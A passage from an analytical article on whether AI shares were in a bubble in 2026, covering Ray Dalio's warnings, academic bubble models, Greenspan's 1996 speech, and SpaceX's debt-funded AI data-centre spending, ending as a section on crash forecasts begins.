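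Timing was hard even for the run-ups that ended in a crash. On average, prices rose about another 30%, peaking about half a year after the run-up first met the definition. Shares that cost $100 when the run-up met the definition would rise to $130 and then, in a 40% crash, fall to $78. Someone who sold at $100 would avoid the loss, but would first see prices rise for about six months.

Some features did help separate the run-ups that crashed from the rest, including volatile prices, accelerating price gains, and heavy sales of new shares. The finding on share sales partly supports Dalio, who names a surge of new shares as one of the things that burst bubbles.

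The 53% does not apply directly to the US stock market in 2026, because the study covers single industries that had doubled in value, while the S&P 500 rose 19% between Dalio's first warning and the Singapore speech. The study's figures are a better guide to chipmakers or other groups of AI shares, but only those that met the threshold.

Booms in whole national markets have ended in crashes less often. William Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) examined stock markets around the world from the start of the twentieth century and found that markets that had doubled in value gave back those gains only about 10% of the time. Booms that ended in crashes are easier to remember than those that continued. The two studies' results differ partly because they use different definitions, but it is also plausible that an industry can overbuild much more easily than a whole economy can.

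### Why do investors stay in a market they think is too high?

A bubble may continue even when many professionals believe that prices are too high, because they may not sell immediately. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained why in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003).

In their model, prices at first increase for good reason. At some unknown moment they rise above what the shares are worth. Professional investors discover this one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. No single investor is big enough to bring the price down. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or after a fixed maximum time if too few sell.

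Suppose ten funds find out about a bubble, one each month, and the price collapses once four have sold. Each fund waits three months after finding out, to gain a little more from the rise. The first fund sells in month four and the fourth in month seven, when the bubble bursts. By then seven funds know about it. Three have sold at high prices, the fourth is selling as the collapse begins, and the fifth, sixth and seventh lose money even though they had correctly identified the bubble.

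The waiting is rational, because each investor weighs what another month would earn against the chance of a burst that month. For example, if AI shares are rising by 3% a month and cash earns 0.4%, staying for another month gains 2.6 percentage points over cash unless the bubble bursts. If a burst would cost 40%, staying pays as long as the chance of one that month is below about 6%. A 6% chance each month means a 52% chance over a year. An investor can therefore believe that a crash within the year is more likely than not and still have a good reason to hold the shares until next month.

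Some evidence suggests that professionals behave like this. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), studied the shares that hedge funds reported owning between 1998 and 2000. The funds were heavily invested in technology, but they reduced many of their holdings before the prices of those particular shares collapsed, so on the whole they profited.

In the model, investors want to sell at the same time as the others, so a piece of news can bring prices down just by giving everyone the same cue, even if it contains little information. A famous investor's speech could be such a cue. If few people act on it, holders learn that others are staying, and the bubble may grow stronger. The 0.2% fall on 7 October suggests that very few investors took Dalio's speech as a signal to sell.

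The model fits 2026 less well in another respect. Its bubble can last only because investors are unsure how many others know about it. By October, Dalio and Grantham had been talking about an AI bubble on television and podcasts for months, so almost every professional must have heard the idea. But investors disagreed about whether it was right. Goldman Sachs, for example, saw no bubble in valuations. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model can explain why someone who believes in the bubble keeps holding, but many holders in 2026 thought the price was fair.

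### Greenspan's warning in 1996

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the best-known early warning of the dot-com bubble. On 5 December 1996, in the middle of a long dinner speech in Washington about central banking, he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed up prices too far. He made no forecast. Share prices fell sharply in Asia the next day. In New York the Dow dropped by about 2% in early trading and finished less than 1% down.

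The S&P 500 closed at 744 on the day of Greenspan's speech and peaked 39 months later, on 24 March 2000, at 1,527, more than double that level. The Nasdaq Composite rose from about 1,300 to 5,049, including an 86% gain in 1999 alone. Anyone who sold in response to Greenspan's question missed these gains.

Then prices collapsed, and the S&P 500 bottomed out at 777 in October 2002, only 4% higher than at the time of Greenspan's speech nearly six years earlier. Short-term US government bills had returned about 25% over that period, so someone who sold shares at the time of the speech and bought bills came out slightly ahead of someone who kept the shares, even counting dividends. Whether Greenspan's warning looks right therefore depends on the date chosen, since it had seemed absurd at the market's peak in early 2000.

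It also bears on Dalio's forecast of very low returns over ten years. In December 2006, ten years after the speech, the S&P 500 stood at about 1,415, up 90%, or 6.6% a year before dividends, which is not a poor return. Someone who bought at the peak in March 2000 had lost more than 20% ten years later. High prices tend to come before low long-run returns, but a warning can come so early that the next ten years don't bear it out.

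### Dalio's record as a forecaster

Dalio's most famous mistake came in 1982. After Mexico defaulted on its debts that August, he predicted a depression, both on television and in testimony to Congress. But US shares had just begun one of their longest rises. In his book *Principles* (2017), he describes losing so much money that he had to lay off all his employees and borrow $4,000 from his father.

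Dalio's greatest success came in the 2008 financial crisis. Bridgewater had studied earlier debt crises and saw the danger in advance, and its main fund gained about 9% in a year when the S&P 500 lost 37%, including dividends.

Some of his later calls were too optimistic. In January 2018 he said that people holding cash would feel "pretty stupid", and the S&P 500 ended that year lower than it began. In January 2020 he said that "cash is trash". Within about two months the pandemic had cut share prices by a third, though they recovered by the end of the summer. So he doesn't predict disaster every year, which gives his warnings about AI a little more weight.

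These examples can't provide a success rate, because they are the calls people remember and most had no deadline or probability to judge them against. Grantham's record has the same problem. Lichtenberg credits him with spotting the Japanese, dot-com and US housing bubbles before they burst. But Grantham also thought an enormous bubble was already bursting in 2022, and his memoir is called *The Making of a Permabear*, a bear being an investor who expects prices to fall. A fair assessment would have to count every warning he has given, including those that came years too early.

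### Is a warning without a date any use?

Dalio's defenders can say that a warning about risk is useful even without a date, just as engineers in Tokyo design for earthquakes that nobody can predict. In a 40% crash, a saver with $100,000 would lose $32,000 if $80,000 of it were in shares, but $20,000 if $50,000 were. If the saver needs the money for a house in three years, the smaller holding makes sense when the danger is high, even if nobody knows when a crash will come. Dalio's own advice in November 2025 didn't depend on timing either, as he told people to stay invested, spread their money and hold some gold as protection.

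I find this defence persuasive for the November warning but less so for the October one. Someone can advise that "expensive markets are risky, so own a bit less" without predicting when the bubble will burst, but "close" is a claim about timing, and listeners will naturally treat it as one.

The main objection is that a warning without a deadline is almost impossible to prove wrong. The S&P 500 falls by 20% or more every few years, for many reasons. Someone who says that a crash is coming will eventually see one and can take credit for predicting it, even if prices double first. If the market had risen until 2029, Dalio could have said that the cycle was long. After it fell in November 2026, his supporters could say that the burst had begun.

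Dalio could have made his warning testable by giving a probability and a date, such as a 60% chance that the Nasdaq Composite would lose a third of its value before the end of 2027. Readers could then check the result, and after many such forecasts they could see whether events he called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time.

The closest thing to such a forecast came from "Digital Ray", an AI chatbot that imitates Dalio and draws on his articles, posts and interviews. In November 2025 it gave a 65% to 75% chance of a "meaningful correction" in AI-related shares by the end of 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Dalio did not give that number himself. The November 2026 sell-off would probably count as a meaningful correction, although the chatbot did not define the term. One outcome is little evidence that 70% was the right figure, since the sell-off would also have been consistent with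 a 40% forecast.

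## Could SpaceX be what bursts the bubble?

Dalio did not name a company when he spoke in Singapore, but in a Motley Fool article of 11 October, Jeremy Bowman asked when the AI bubble could pop and whether SpaceX could be the cause. According to the article's summary, SpaceX was taking on debt only four months after its IPO. Bowman's question implies a testable idea, that one company's need for money could trigger a fall in AI shares generally.

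Bowman had made a similar case in May, before the IPO. He compared a valuation of $2 trillion with the company's yearly revenue of $19.3 billion, which gives a price-to-sales ratio of about 104.

The revenue figure matches the company's accounts. SpaceX took in $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $0.6 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026), so revenue for the twelve months to March was $19.3 billion.

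A ratio of 104 is demanding. If SpaceX kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, it would earn $3.9 billion a year on revenue of $19.3 billion, a return of 0.2% on $2 trillion. To earn its buyers 5%, it would need revenue of $500 billion, about 26 times as much. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has forecast revenue of $1 trillion by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years from its level in autumn 2026 to reach that figure.

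The ratio has since fallen a long way, mostly because revenue has grown. At the IPO price, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, or 92 times its sales. By mid-November its shares were slightly above that price, but revenue for the latest four quarters had grown to about $32 billion. That makes the ratio about 57, if the number of shares had not changed much. This is still very high, but Bowman's argument from price was weaker in November than in May. His October argument about debt is a separate matter.

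### Why a rocket company counts as an AI company

Before going public, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US regulator before the IPO, presents the purchase as a way to combine rockets and satellites with AI. The company hopes eventually to launch satellites that do AI computing in orbit.

For now, most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from computers on the ground. The company fills data centres with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and rents them out. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to ICT Business. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX signed computing contracts worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that its capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier, as work continued on its Colossus II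 data centre. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

The AI segment's revenue that quarter was $2.56 billion, compared with $962 million for the space segment. In the third quarter, SpaceX reported its AI business as "Super Intelligence", and that segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, slightly more than half of the company's total.

Some buyers at the IPO already saw SpaceX this way. Fortune (2026) interviewed people outside the Nasdaq exchange that day, including Hemanth Golla, who had invested early through his venture fund. Asked what could push the price higher, he pointed to the computing deals with Anthropic and Google and did not mention Mars.

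SpaceX belongs in any discussion of an AI bubble because it sells computing and is one of the biggest buyers of chips. The table compares its spending with its revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Capital spending | Of which AI | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $10.1bn | $7.7bn | −$4.3bn |
| Second | $7.8bn | $18.4bn | $15.8bn | −$0.5bn |
| Third | $14.6bn | $19.6bn | $16.4bn | +$4.4bn |

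Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting things such as buildings, chips and rockets. Accountants spread its cost over several years, so a company can report a profit in a quarter when it spends $5 billion more on equipment than it takes in.

### How SpaceX has raised its money

SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan in March 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). This short-term loan would have kept SpaceX supplied with cash if bad markets had delayed the IPO. SpaceX had $29.1 billion in debt at the end of that quarter.

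The IPO followed on 12 June. News reports put its size at either $75 billion or $86 billion, and either figure would make it the largest IPO in history. The larger figure is 15% higher, which matches the option banks usually have to sell extra shares in a popular IPO.

Ten days later, SpaceX began its first sale of investment-grade bonds. Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies think the borrower is likely to repay, and many insurers and pension funds hold little other debt. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale*, wrote that the sale would pay for AI data centres. But Axios reported that most of the money was for repaying the bridge loan, which would replace old debt with new. Investors placed $89 billion of orders for up to $25 billion of bonds, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*.

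On 7 October, a few hours after Dalio spoke in Singapore, *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) covered a reported plan by SpaceX to borrow a further $40 billion. Bowman's summary very probably refers to this debt, since his article appeared four days later.

Hoffman placed SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta earn enough to pay for much of what they build, and the start-ups had been selling stakes to private investors. SpaceX had just sold a record amount of stock, but its profits were much too small for what it wanted to build, which helps to explain why it borrowed.

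On 25 October, Musk wrote on X that the company had "closed $40B of debt for GPUs". He added that the debt was "primarily callable", meaning SpaceX can repay it early and borrow again more cheaply if interest rates fall. The chips are due in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*.

Musk did not name the lenders, interest rates or repayment dates in his posts, and the broadcaster CNA thought it unclear what he meant by "closed", according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026). The doubt is reasonable because three days earlier, people familiar with the deal had expected lenders to set the rate on one part of it the following week.

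SpaceX owed $38 billion on 30 September, about $9 billion more than in March, a modest increase for a company of its size. Another $40 billion of debt would roughly double the total to $78 billion.

### Can it afford the spending?

SpaceX had $100.8 billion in cash and similar holdings on 19 June. Axios noted that this was more than Microsoft had at the end of its last financial year. But SpaceX spends its cash quickly.

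Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and investment. At SpaceX it fell from about $0.1 billion in 2023 to −$5.4 billion in 2024 and roughly −$14 billion in 2025. In June, Michael Leshock of KeyBanc Capital Markets estimated that it would be −$28 billion for 2026. The Indian investment platform INDmoney (2026) calculated that it had already reached −$25 billion in the first six months, when the business brought in $3.5 billion of cash and SpaceX invested $28.5 billion.

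SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, after $48 billion in the first nine months. That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about four times the 2025 figure. Before the second-quarter results, analysts had expected $48.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

A rough calculation shows why SpaceX wanted to borrow in October despite its cash. It held $51.3 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). SpaceX also reported quarterly adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) of $8.8 billion. If it keeps bringing in that much and spends $37.5 billion a quarter, the gap is $28.7 billion a quarter, so the cash would last less than two quarters, or slightly more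 than three with the new loans.

This calculation makes SpaceX's position look worse than it is. The June figure of $100 billion included marketable securities (investments SpaceX can sell quickly) and the September figure doesn't, so comparing them doesn't show how much money has gone. Revenue is also growing fast. But the calculation supports the main point behind Bowman's question, that SpaceX can only build at this speed if others keep providing money.

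### What lenders charged

In June, SpaceX's bonds paid up to 6.65%. In October, the most expensive part of its new debt was to cost as much as 8.75%, according to *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026). The increase was about two percentage points, or 200 basis points.

DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) had given some of the details on 22 October in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*. The lowest-rated part of the debt was likely to pay about 8.3%, and a safer part, secured by some of SpaceX's chips, about 7.75%. The investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs led the deal.

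AI fears probably don't explain the whole increase, although the headline attributes all of it to them. Government bond yields had reached their highest level of the year in early October, so every company was paying more to borrow. The June bonds were also sold publicly, while the October debt was private credit, which means loans from investment firms that can't easily resell them. Lenders usually want a higher rate for loans that are hard to resell, and a higher one still for letting a borrower repay early. Some of the two points must therefore reflect the terms of the loans, although worry about AI very likely explains part of the rest.

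The extra interest is not large by SpaceX's standards. Two percentage points on $40 billion is $800 million a year, about 2% of what the company planned to spend in a single quarter. At around 8%, total interest on the new debt would be about $3.2 billion a year, compared with the $1.9 billion SpaceX paid on all its debt in 2025.

Higher rates would therefore probably not stop SpaceX from building. It would be much more serious if lenders refused to lend, because the company's only other sources of $40 billion are its cash and a further sale of shares.

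The rating agencies saw this risk from the start. S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch all gave the company investment-grade ratings in June. But S&P expected free cash flow deficits of billions of dollars for several years, and Moody's was unsure how much the data centres would earn, warning of "a wide range of potential monetization outcomes".

### Credit for other AI companies

If SpaceX got into difficulty, other borrowers might feel the effect first. Lenders who lose money on one AI company tend to demand better terms from the next, or refuse to lend. Even a healthy company can make credit scarce for others if it borrows enough. The $40 billion deal was about a quarter of the $165 billion that, by JPMorgan's count, cloud companies, data centres and chip companies raised in the bond market between January and mid-June.

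Loans secured by chips could also spread losses. Suppose a lender advances $70 against $100 of chips, and two years later the chips would sell for only $50 because better ones exist. If the borrower then fails, the lender loses $20 of the $70. If several borrowers fail at once, their lenders all try to sell used chips, and the price drops further. Dalio describes the same kind of forced selling in shares.

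There is good evidence that AI borrowers' troubles affected one another in October 2026, but SpaceX doesn't appear to have been the source. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) described growing anxiety over neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips and have often relied on borrowed money. Investors worried most about the bonds of CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds. SpaceX then had to pay more for its debt. If one company started that month's credit market trouble, CoreWeave is a better candidate than SpaceX.

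Musk claimed that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted that more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. His view deserves some scepticism, because those companies compete with SpaceX for customers and he was explaining why his own company was stronger. The higher rates on SpaceX's debt fit his description of nervous lenders, but they don't show that lending had stopped.

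### Index funds and small investors

People can own SpaceX shares without having chosen them, because an index fund buys whatever is in its index. A new Nasdaq rule let SpaceX into the Nasdaq 100 after only 15 days of trading, so funds tracking the index had to buy around 7 July. Axios' *SpaceX falls under IPO price, as lockup expirations loom* (2026) reports that the shares closed below their IPO price on 16 July, after falling in eight of nine sessions. Some index investors therefore probably lost money almost immediately.

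Fund investors' losses on a single company would usually be small. If SpaceX made up 2% of a fund and its shares fell by half, someone with $100,000 in the fund would lose $1,000. A loss of that size wouldn't force many people to sell other investments.

Individuals who bought the shares directly had more to lose, but the public could trade only a small fraction of the company. SpaceX sold about 640 million shares in the IPO ($86 billion / $135), or 5% of the total. At the highest price in June, $225.64, the whole company was worth almost $3 trillion. By the close on 5 August, its value had dropped by about $1.5 trillion. But employees, early investors and Musk owned nearly all the shares, and agreements known as lockups prevented most of them from selling. The 640 million shares that the public held lost about $75 billion over the same period.

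The fall did less damage than its size suggests, partly because most of the $1.5 trillion was paper wealth in shares that their owners could not yet sell. The danger would be greater if many holders had borrowed against their shares.

There is more evidence of harm from SpaceX's success than from its troubles. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) reports that a group of other shares dropped sharply after the June IPO, and that the losses contributed to the near-failure of the hedge fund Situational Awareness. One plausible explanation is that investors sold those shares to buy SpaceX, which is how Dalio expects new shares to drain money from old ones. In August, Fortune described the SpaceX listing as a test of his argument. If so, the early result was mixed, since the new supply hurt some investors but the main US indexes went on to new records.

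### Chip and data-centre orders

SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI in the third quarter, and most of that money went to its suppliers as revenue. If SpaceX had halved that spending, chipmakers, builders and power companies would have lost around $8 billion in sales. Their share prices depend on continued growth, so even a smaller cut might alarm investors.

But a cancelled order only hurts a chipmaker if nobody else wants the chips. Morgan Stanley expected SpaceX's capacity to grow from 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026 to more than 8 by the end of 2027, and named chips, power and financing as the limits. While chips are scarce, another company will buy the ones SpaceX gives up. A cancellation would do much more damage after demand had weakened everywhere, but SpaceX would hardly be the trigger by then.

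Problems at SpaceX could also hurt its customers, and vice versa. If SpaceX failed to finish its data centres, Anthropic and Google would have to find computing capacity elsewhere. SpaceX, in turn, depends on customers who may themselves need to raise money. In June it announced a deal with Reflection, a start-up, that could bring in $6.3 billion, but only if Reflection can pay.

No sign of cancelled orders had appeared by the third quarter. SpaceX's capital spending rose in every quarter of 2026, including the one when its shares hit their lowest price. Patra and Kapadia (2026) reported in *SpaceX postQ* that analysts raised their forecasts for the company's earnings and capital spending after the second-quarter results.

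### Listings by other AI companies

The fourth way trouble could spread is through the IPO market. Investors who lose money on one famous IPO may refuse to buy the next, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to follow SpaceX. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios to expect the same fall in other shares "two more times" if those companies also sell only a small portion of their stock.

SpaceX gave buyers of new shares a reason to hesitate. In August, its stock ranked in the bottom third by performance among the year's US IPOs that had raised at least $50 million, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier* (2026). Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, which tracks IPOs, called SpaceX a "cautionary tale" for people hoping for a quick profit.

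Kennedy also pointed out that Facebook and Uber had fallen after their own IPOs and recovered. Facebook is the more useful comparison because its May 2012 listing, like SpaceX's, was one of the largest ever and disappointed buyers. Its shares fell from $38 to less than $18 by September, a steeper drop than SpaceX's from its IPO price, but passed $38 again in the summer of 2013. The S&P 500 rose 13% in 2012, so one badly received technology listing need not bring down the market.

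The comparison with Facebook is limited because Facebook was already profitable when it went public and did not have to borrow tens of billions of dollars a year to keep growing. A long closure of the IPO market would have hurt Facebook much less than it would hurt AI companies in 2026.

### Why SpaceX might hold up

SpaceX has a profitable business that does not depend on AI. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, provides most of the revenue in its connectivity segment, which Fortune (2026) called SpaceX's "big cash source". In the second quarter, connectivity made $1.7 billion in operating profit (profit before interest and tax) on $4.3 billion of revenue. By the end of September, quarterly revenue had reached $5.2 billion and Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers.

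If SpaceX pays an average of 6% on its old debt of $38 billion and 8% on the new $40 billion, its yearly interest is about $5.5 billion. At the second-quarter rate, connectivity profit would be $6.8 billion a year. Starlink could therefore roughly cover the interest by itself, which helps to explain the investment-grade ratings, but it would have very little left for buying chips.

Musk also cited launches as a reason SpaceX could still borrow, but they are a weaker reason than Starlink. The space segment lost $542 million in the second quarter because the company was investing heavily in Starship, its largest rocket. The segment's contracts still have some value to lenders, and SpaceX as a whole had a $47.5 billion backlog of orders, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

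The third-quarter profit of $4.4 billion beat analysts' expectations, but operating profit was only $2.8 billion. At least $1.6 billion must have come from outside the ordinary business, for example from investment gains or a tax benefit, and may not happen again.

SpaceX could also slow its spending on AI. In the third quarter it spent about $3.2 billion on things other than AI. If it had bought no chips and built no data centres, its $8.8 billion of adjusted EBITDA would have covered that spending and its interest, with several billion dollars left over. It is therefore unlikely to go bankrupt soon.

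Lenders would welcome a sudden cut in SpaceX's spending, because the company would keep more cash for repayments. Chipmakers, however, would lose one of their largest customers. So SpaceX's strong finances make a default unlikely, but they don't rule out a spending cut that could set off a fall in AI shares.

The other businesses that protect SpaceX are also shrinking as a share of its revenue. AI brought in about 33% of revenue in the second quarter and 52% in the third. If that continues, SpaceX will increasingly resemble the neoclouds that Musk expects to fail, though it will still have a large internet business.

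### The shares and the wider market

SpaceX's shares have already fallen by half once, which makes it possible to check what happened to everything else.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the $135 IPO price | US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | $225.64 (highest during the day) | +67% | Rising since January |
| 16 July | $131.11 | −3% | Still well above January's level |
| 5 August | $108.27 (record low) | −20% | S&P 500 record in the same month |
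| 20 October | $147.79 | +9% | Two weeks after a further S&P 500 record |
| 12 November | $139.94 | +4% | A week before the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its high |

SpaceX's shares first fell sharply on 22 June, losing more than 16% and about $400 billion of value in one day. The worst stretch followed the second-quarter results on 4 August. Revenue had nearly doubled, but investors disliked the company's spending, and the shares fell almost 14% the next day to $108.27, according to Towfighi in *SpaceX rises 6% after more than 900 million shares are unlocked*.

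The day after that, lockups expired on more than 900 million shares, more than doubling the number that the public could trade. The price rose by more than 6%, although many people had expected it to fall again and SpaceX had been the most heavily shorted US stock of the previous 30 days. Investors had known the date for weeks, so those who wanted to avoid the new supply had probably sold already. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, also have to buy shares to take their profits.

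*DotCom Mania* (2003), by Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, blames lockups for part of the dot-com crash. It argues that optimists set the price of internet shares while insiders were unable to sell, and that prices collapsed once lockups on many shares expired in late 1999 and 2000. SpaceX got through its first lockup expiry without such a collapse, but later ones were still to come. By June 2027 nearly half of its shares will be free to trade, with Musk owning the rest.

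What happened over the summer is the best evidence against Bowman's idea. SpaceX shares fell by half from their peak, and small investors and some index funds took losses, but the S&P 500 still set a record on 6 October. If a falling SpaceX share price were enough to burst the bubble, it should have done so in August.

The evidence from the autumn is less clear. SpaceX's shares gained 37% between 5 August and 20 October, but the S&P 500 also set records in that period. After the company reported its third-quarter profit on the evening of 20 October, the price rose another 6.6% in after-hours trading, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). Two days later, AI shares pulled the US indexes down sharply. Most traders could not have been reacting to the high interest rates on SpaceX's debt, because DiMauro and Hoffman published their report on it at 4.09 pm in New York,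 nine minutes after the exchange had closed. Some could have heard about the rates earlier from lenders. By 12 November, shortly before the wider sell-off in the week to 20 November, SpaceX's shares were 5% below their 20 October close.

SpaceX's shares fell over the summer, but the fall did not test its ability to borrow, because it had $100 billion in hand in August and could carry on without raising more. It would be in a weaker position if its shares fell by half again in 2027 and it had twice as much debt, chips still to pay for and less cash. Lenders would then be deciding whether to fund it while shareholders were selling. Axios wrote in June that share prices "really need to keep going up" for money to keep reaching AI projects, and that would apply to SpaceX more than to most companies.

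## Which other triggers did commentators name?

Besides SpaceX's borrowing, writers and analysts thought a fall in AI shares could start with a high inflation figure, a cash shortage at the companies building data centres, a large supply of new shares, or selling by company insiders. By early December there was some market evidence on each, and an election had hurt the markets more in one day than any of the inflation reports had.

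### A high inflation reading

On 7 October, 24/7 Wall St. argued that an unexpectedly high inflation figure could hurt AI shares more than "any revenue miss". High inflation leads traders to expect higher interest rates, which make profits far in the future worth less today. If the site was right, such a figure should also hurt AI shares more than other shares.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the September figures a week later, on 14 October. Consumer prices had risen 0.6% in September and 3.7% over the year, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.1% that day, which fits the argument.

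The next inflation report fits it less well. Cameron (2026) wrote in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that prices rose 0.4% in October and core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 0.3%. Analysts had expected 0.3% and 0.2%, respectively. Over a year, monthly rises of 0.4% add up to 4.9%, and rises of 0.3% to 3.7%. There was no official 12-month rate because the 2025 government shutdown had interrupted data collection, leaving no figure for October 2025.

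Bond traders reacted at once, and the ten-year yield jumped from 4.88% to 4.98%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks stumble after a discouraging update on inflation* (2026). Earlier that day Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had said that a core figure of 0.3% should make the Fed consider raising rates by half a point rather than the usual quarter. Shares barely moved. Half an hour after trading began, the S&P 500 was down 0.2%, the Dow 0.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite only 0.1%. Half an hour is a short time to judge by, but the S&P 500's long losing streak that month did not begin until two days later.

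Bad sales news had a larger effect. On 4 December investors learned that OpenAI had ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target and roughly the same as two months earlier. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Interest rates can't have been the cause, because the ten-year yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02% that day, and after a weak jobs report traders expected two rate rises in 2027 instead of three.

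Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also fell 7.8% that day after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips. It is therefore unclear how much a revenue miss alone would move AI shares, but the day's falls show that they can drop sharply while the outlook for rates improves.

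The bureau was not due to publish November's inflation figures until 10 December, the day after a Fed meeting. Traders saw a 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates at that meeting.

### The midterm elections

On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5% and the Dow lost more than 1,800 points. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and investors worried about what that meant for AI regulation and new data centres, according to Compton (2026) in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*. Tighter rules could leave a company without a data centre to run the chips it has already bought.

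Dalio's June warning about the period after these elections got the date right, but it concerned government debt and taxes, not AI.

### Spending faster than the cash comes in

Dalio spoke again in Singapore on 8 October, at the Milken Institute Asia Summit. He said another weakness was that companies can report profits while they keep investing "without getting cash back from those investments". As at SpaceX, they pay for chips at the start but deduct the cost from profits over several years.

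In *Ray Dalio Warns Stocks Are Running Out of Room for Error*, Duprey (2026) collected the figures from the latest quarterly results that companies had reported by 11 October. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Spent per $100 of cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.7bn | $21.3bn | $11 |
| Microsoft | $35.8bn | $19.6bn | $65 |
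| Meta | $30.1bn | $0.8bn | $97 |
| Alphabet | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn | $115 |
| Oracle | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn | $123 |
| CoreWeave | $6.4bn | −$5.7bn | $944 |

The five companies below Nvidia spent $146 billion between them and had $3.4 billion left over. Without Microsoft they would have been $16 billion short. Meta's free cash flow had dropped 91% in a year.

The companies have covered the gap with money from investors and lenders. Alphabet raised $49.6 billion from new shares and $20.3 billion from debt, and stopped buying back shares. Meta's long-term debt reached $84 billion. Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares, and its quarterly interest bill rose 55% to $1.4 billion. Its finance chief would not say when free cash flow would turn positive.

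If debt became a trigger, the bond market would probably show it first. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026), a July article in Fortune, reported that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300 billion of bonds since the start of 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, tracked the ratio of investors' orders to hyperscaler bonds on sale. A sale fails if this ratio is below 1. It fell from almost 5 in February to less than 2 in July, while the ratio for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point.

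In July Amazon had to offer up to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on the longest bonds in a $25 billion sale. Even on the full $25 billion, that would cost about $50 million a year, a small sum for Amazon. Slok's falling ratio is a more serious sign than the extra yield, although it partly reflects how many bonds were on offer. Slok's employer, Apollo, also lends to AI companies and earns more when they pay higher interest.

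### Can signed orders fill the gap?

Cloud companies answer that customers have already promised to pay. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed commercial orders that it had yet to deliver, and Oracle had reported $523 billion a month earlier. Against those figures, a few quarters of negative cash flow look like the normal cost of building what customers have ordered.

But these orders depend on customers being able to pay, and OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's total, or $281 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue in November 2026. OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow quickly or investors keep funding it.

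OpenAI has no public shares, but when it misses a sales target, its orders with listed companies lose value. This helps to explain why Oracle's shares fell on 4 December to their lowest level in more than three years.

Cheaper competitors could cause the same damage. Ma reported that chip shares tumbled in July after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that cost much less to use than the best American ones. If customers switch, American AI companies earn less and order fewer chips.

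### Two forecasts of a crash

Two analysts turned the shortage of cash into forecasts with numbers and dates, which Dalio had not done.

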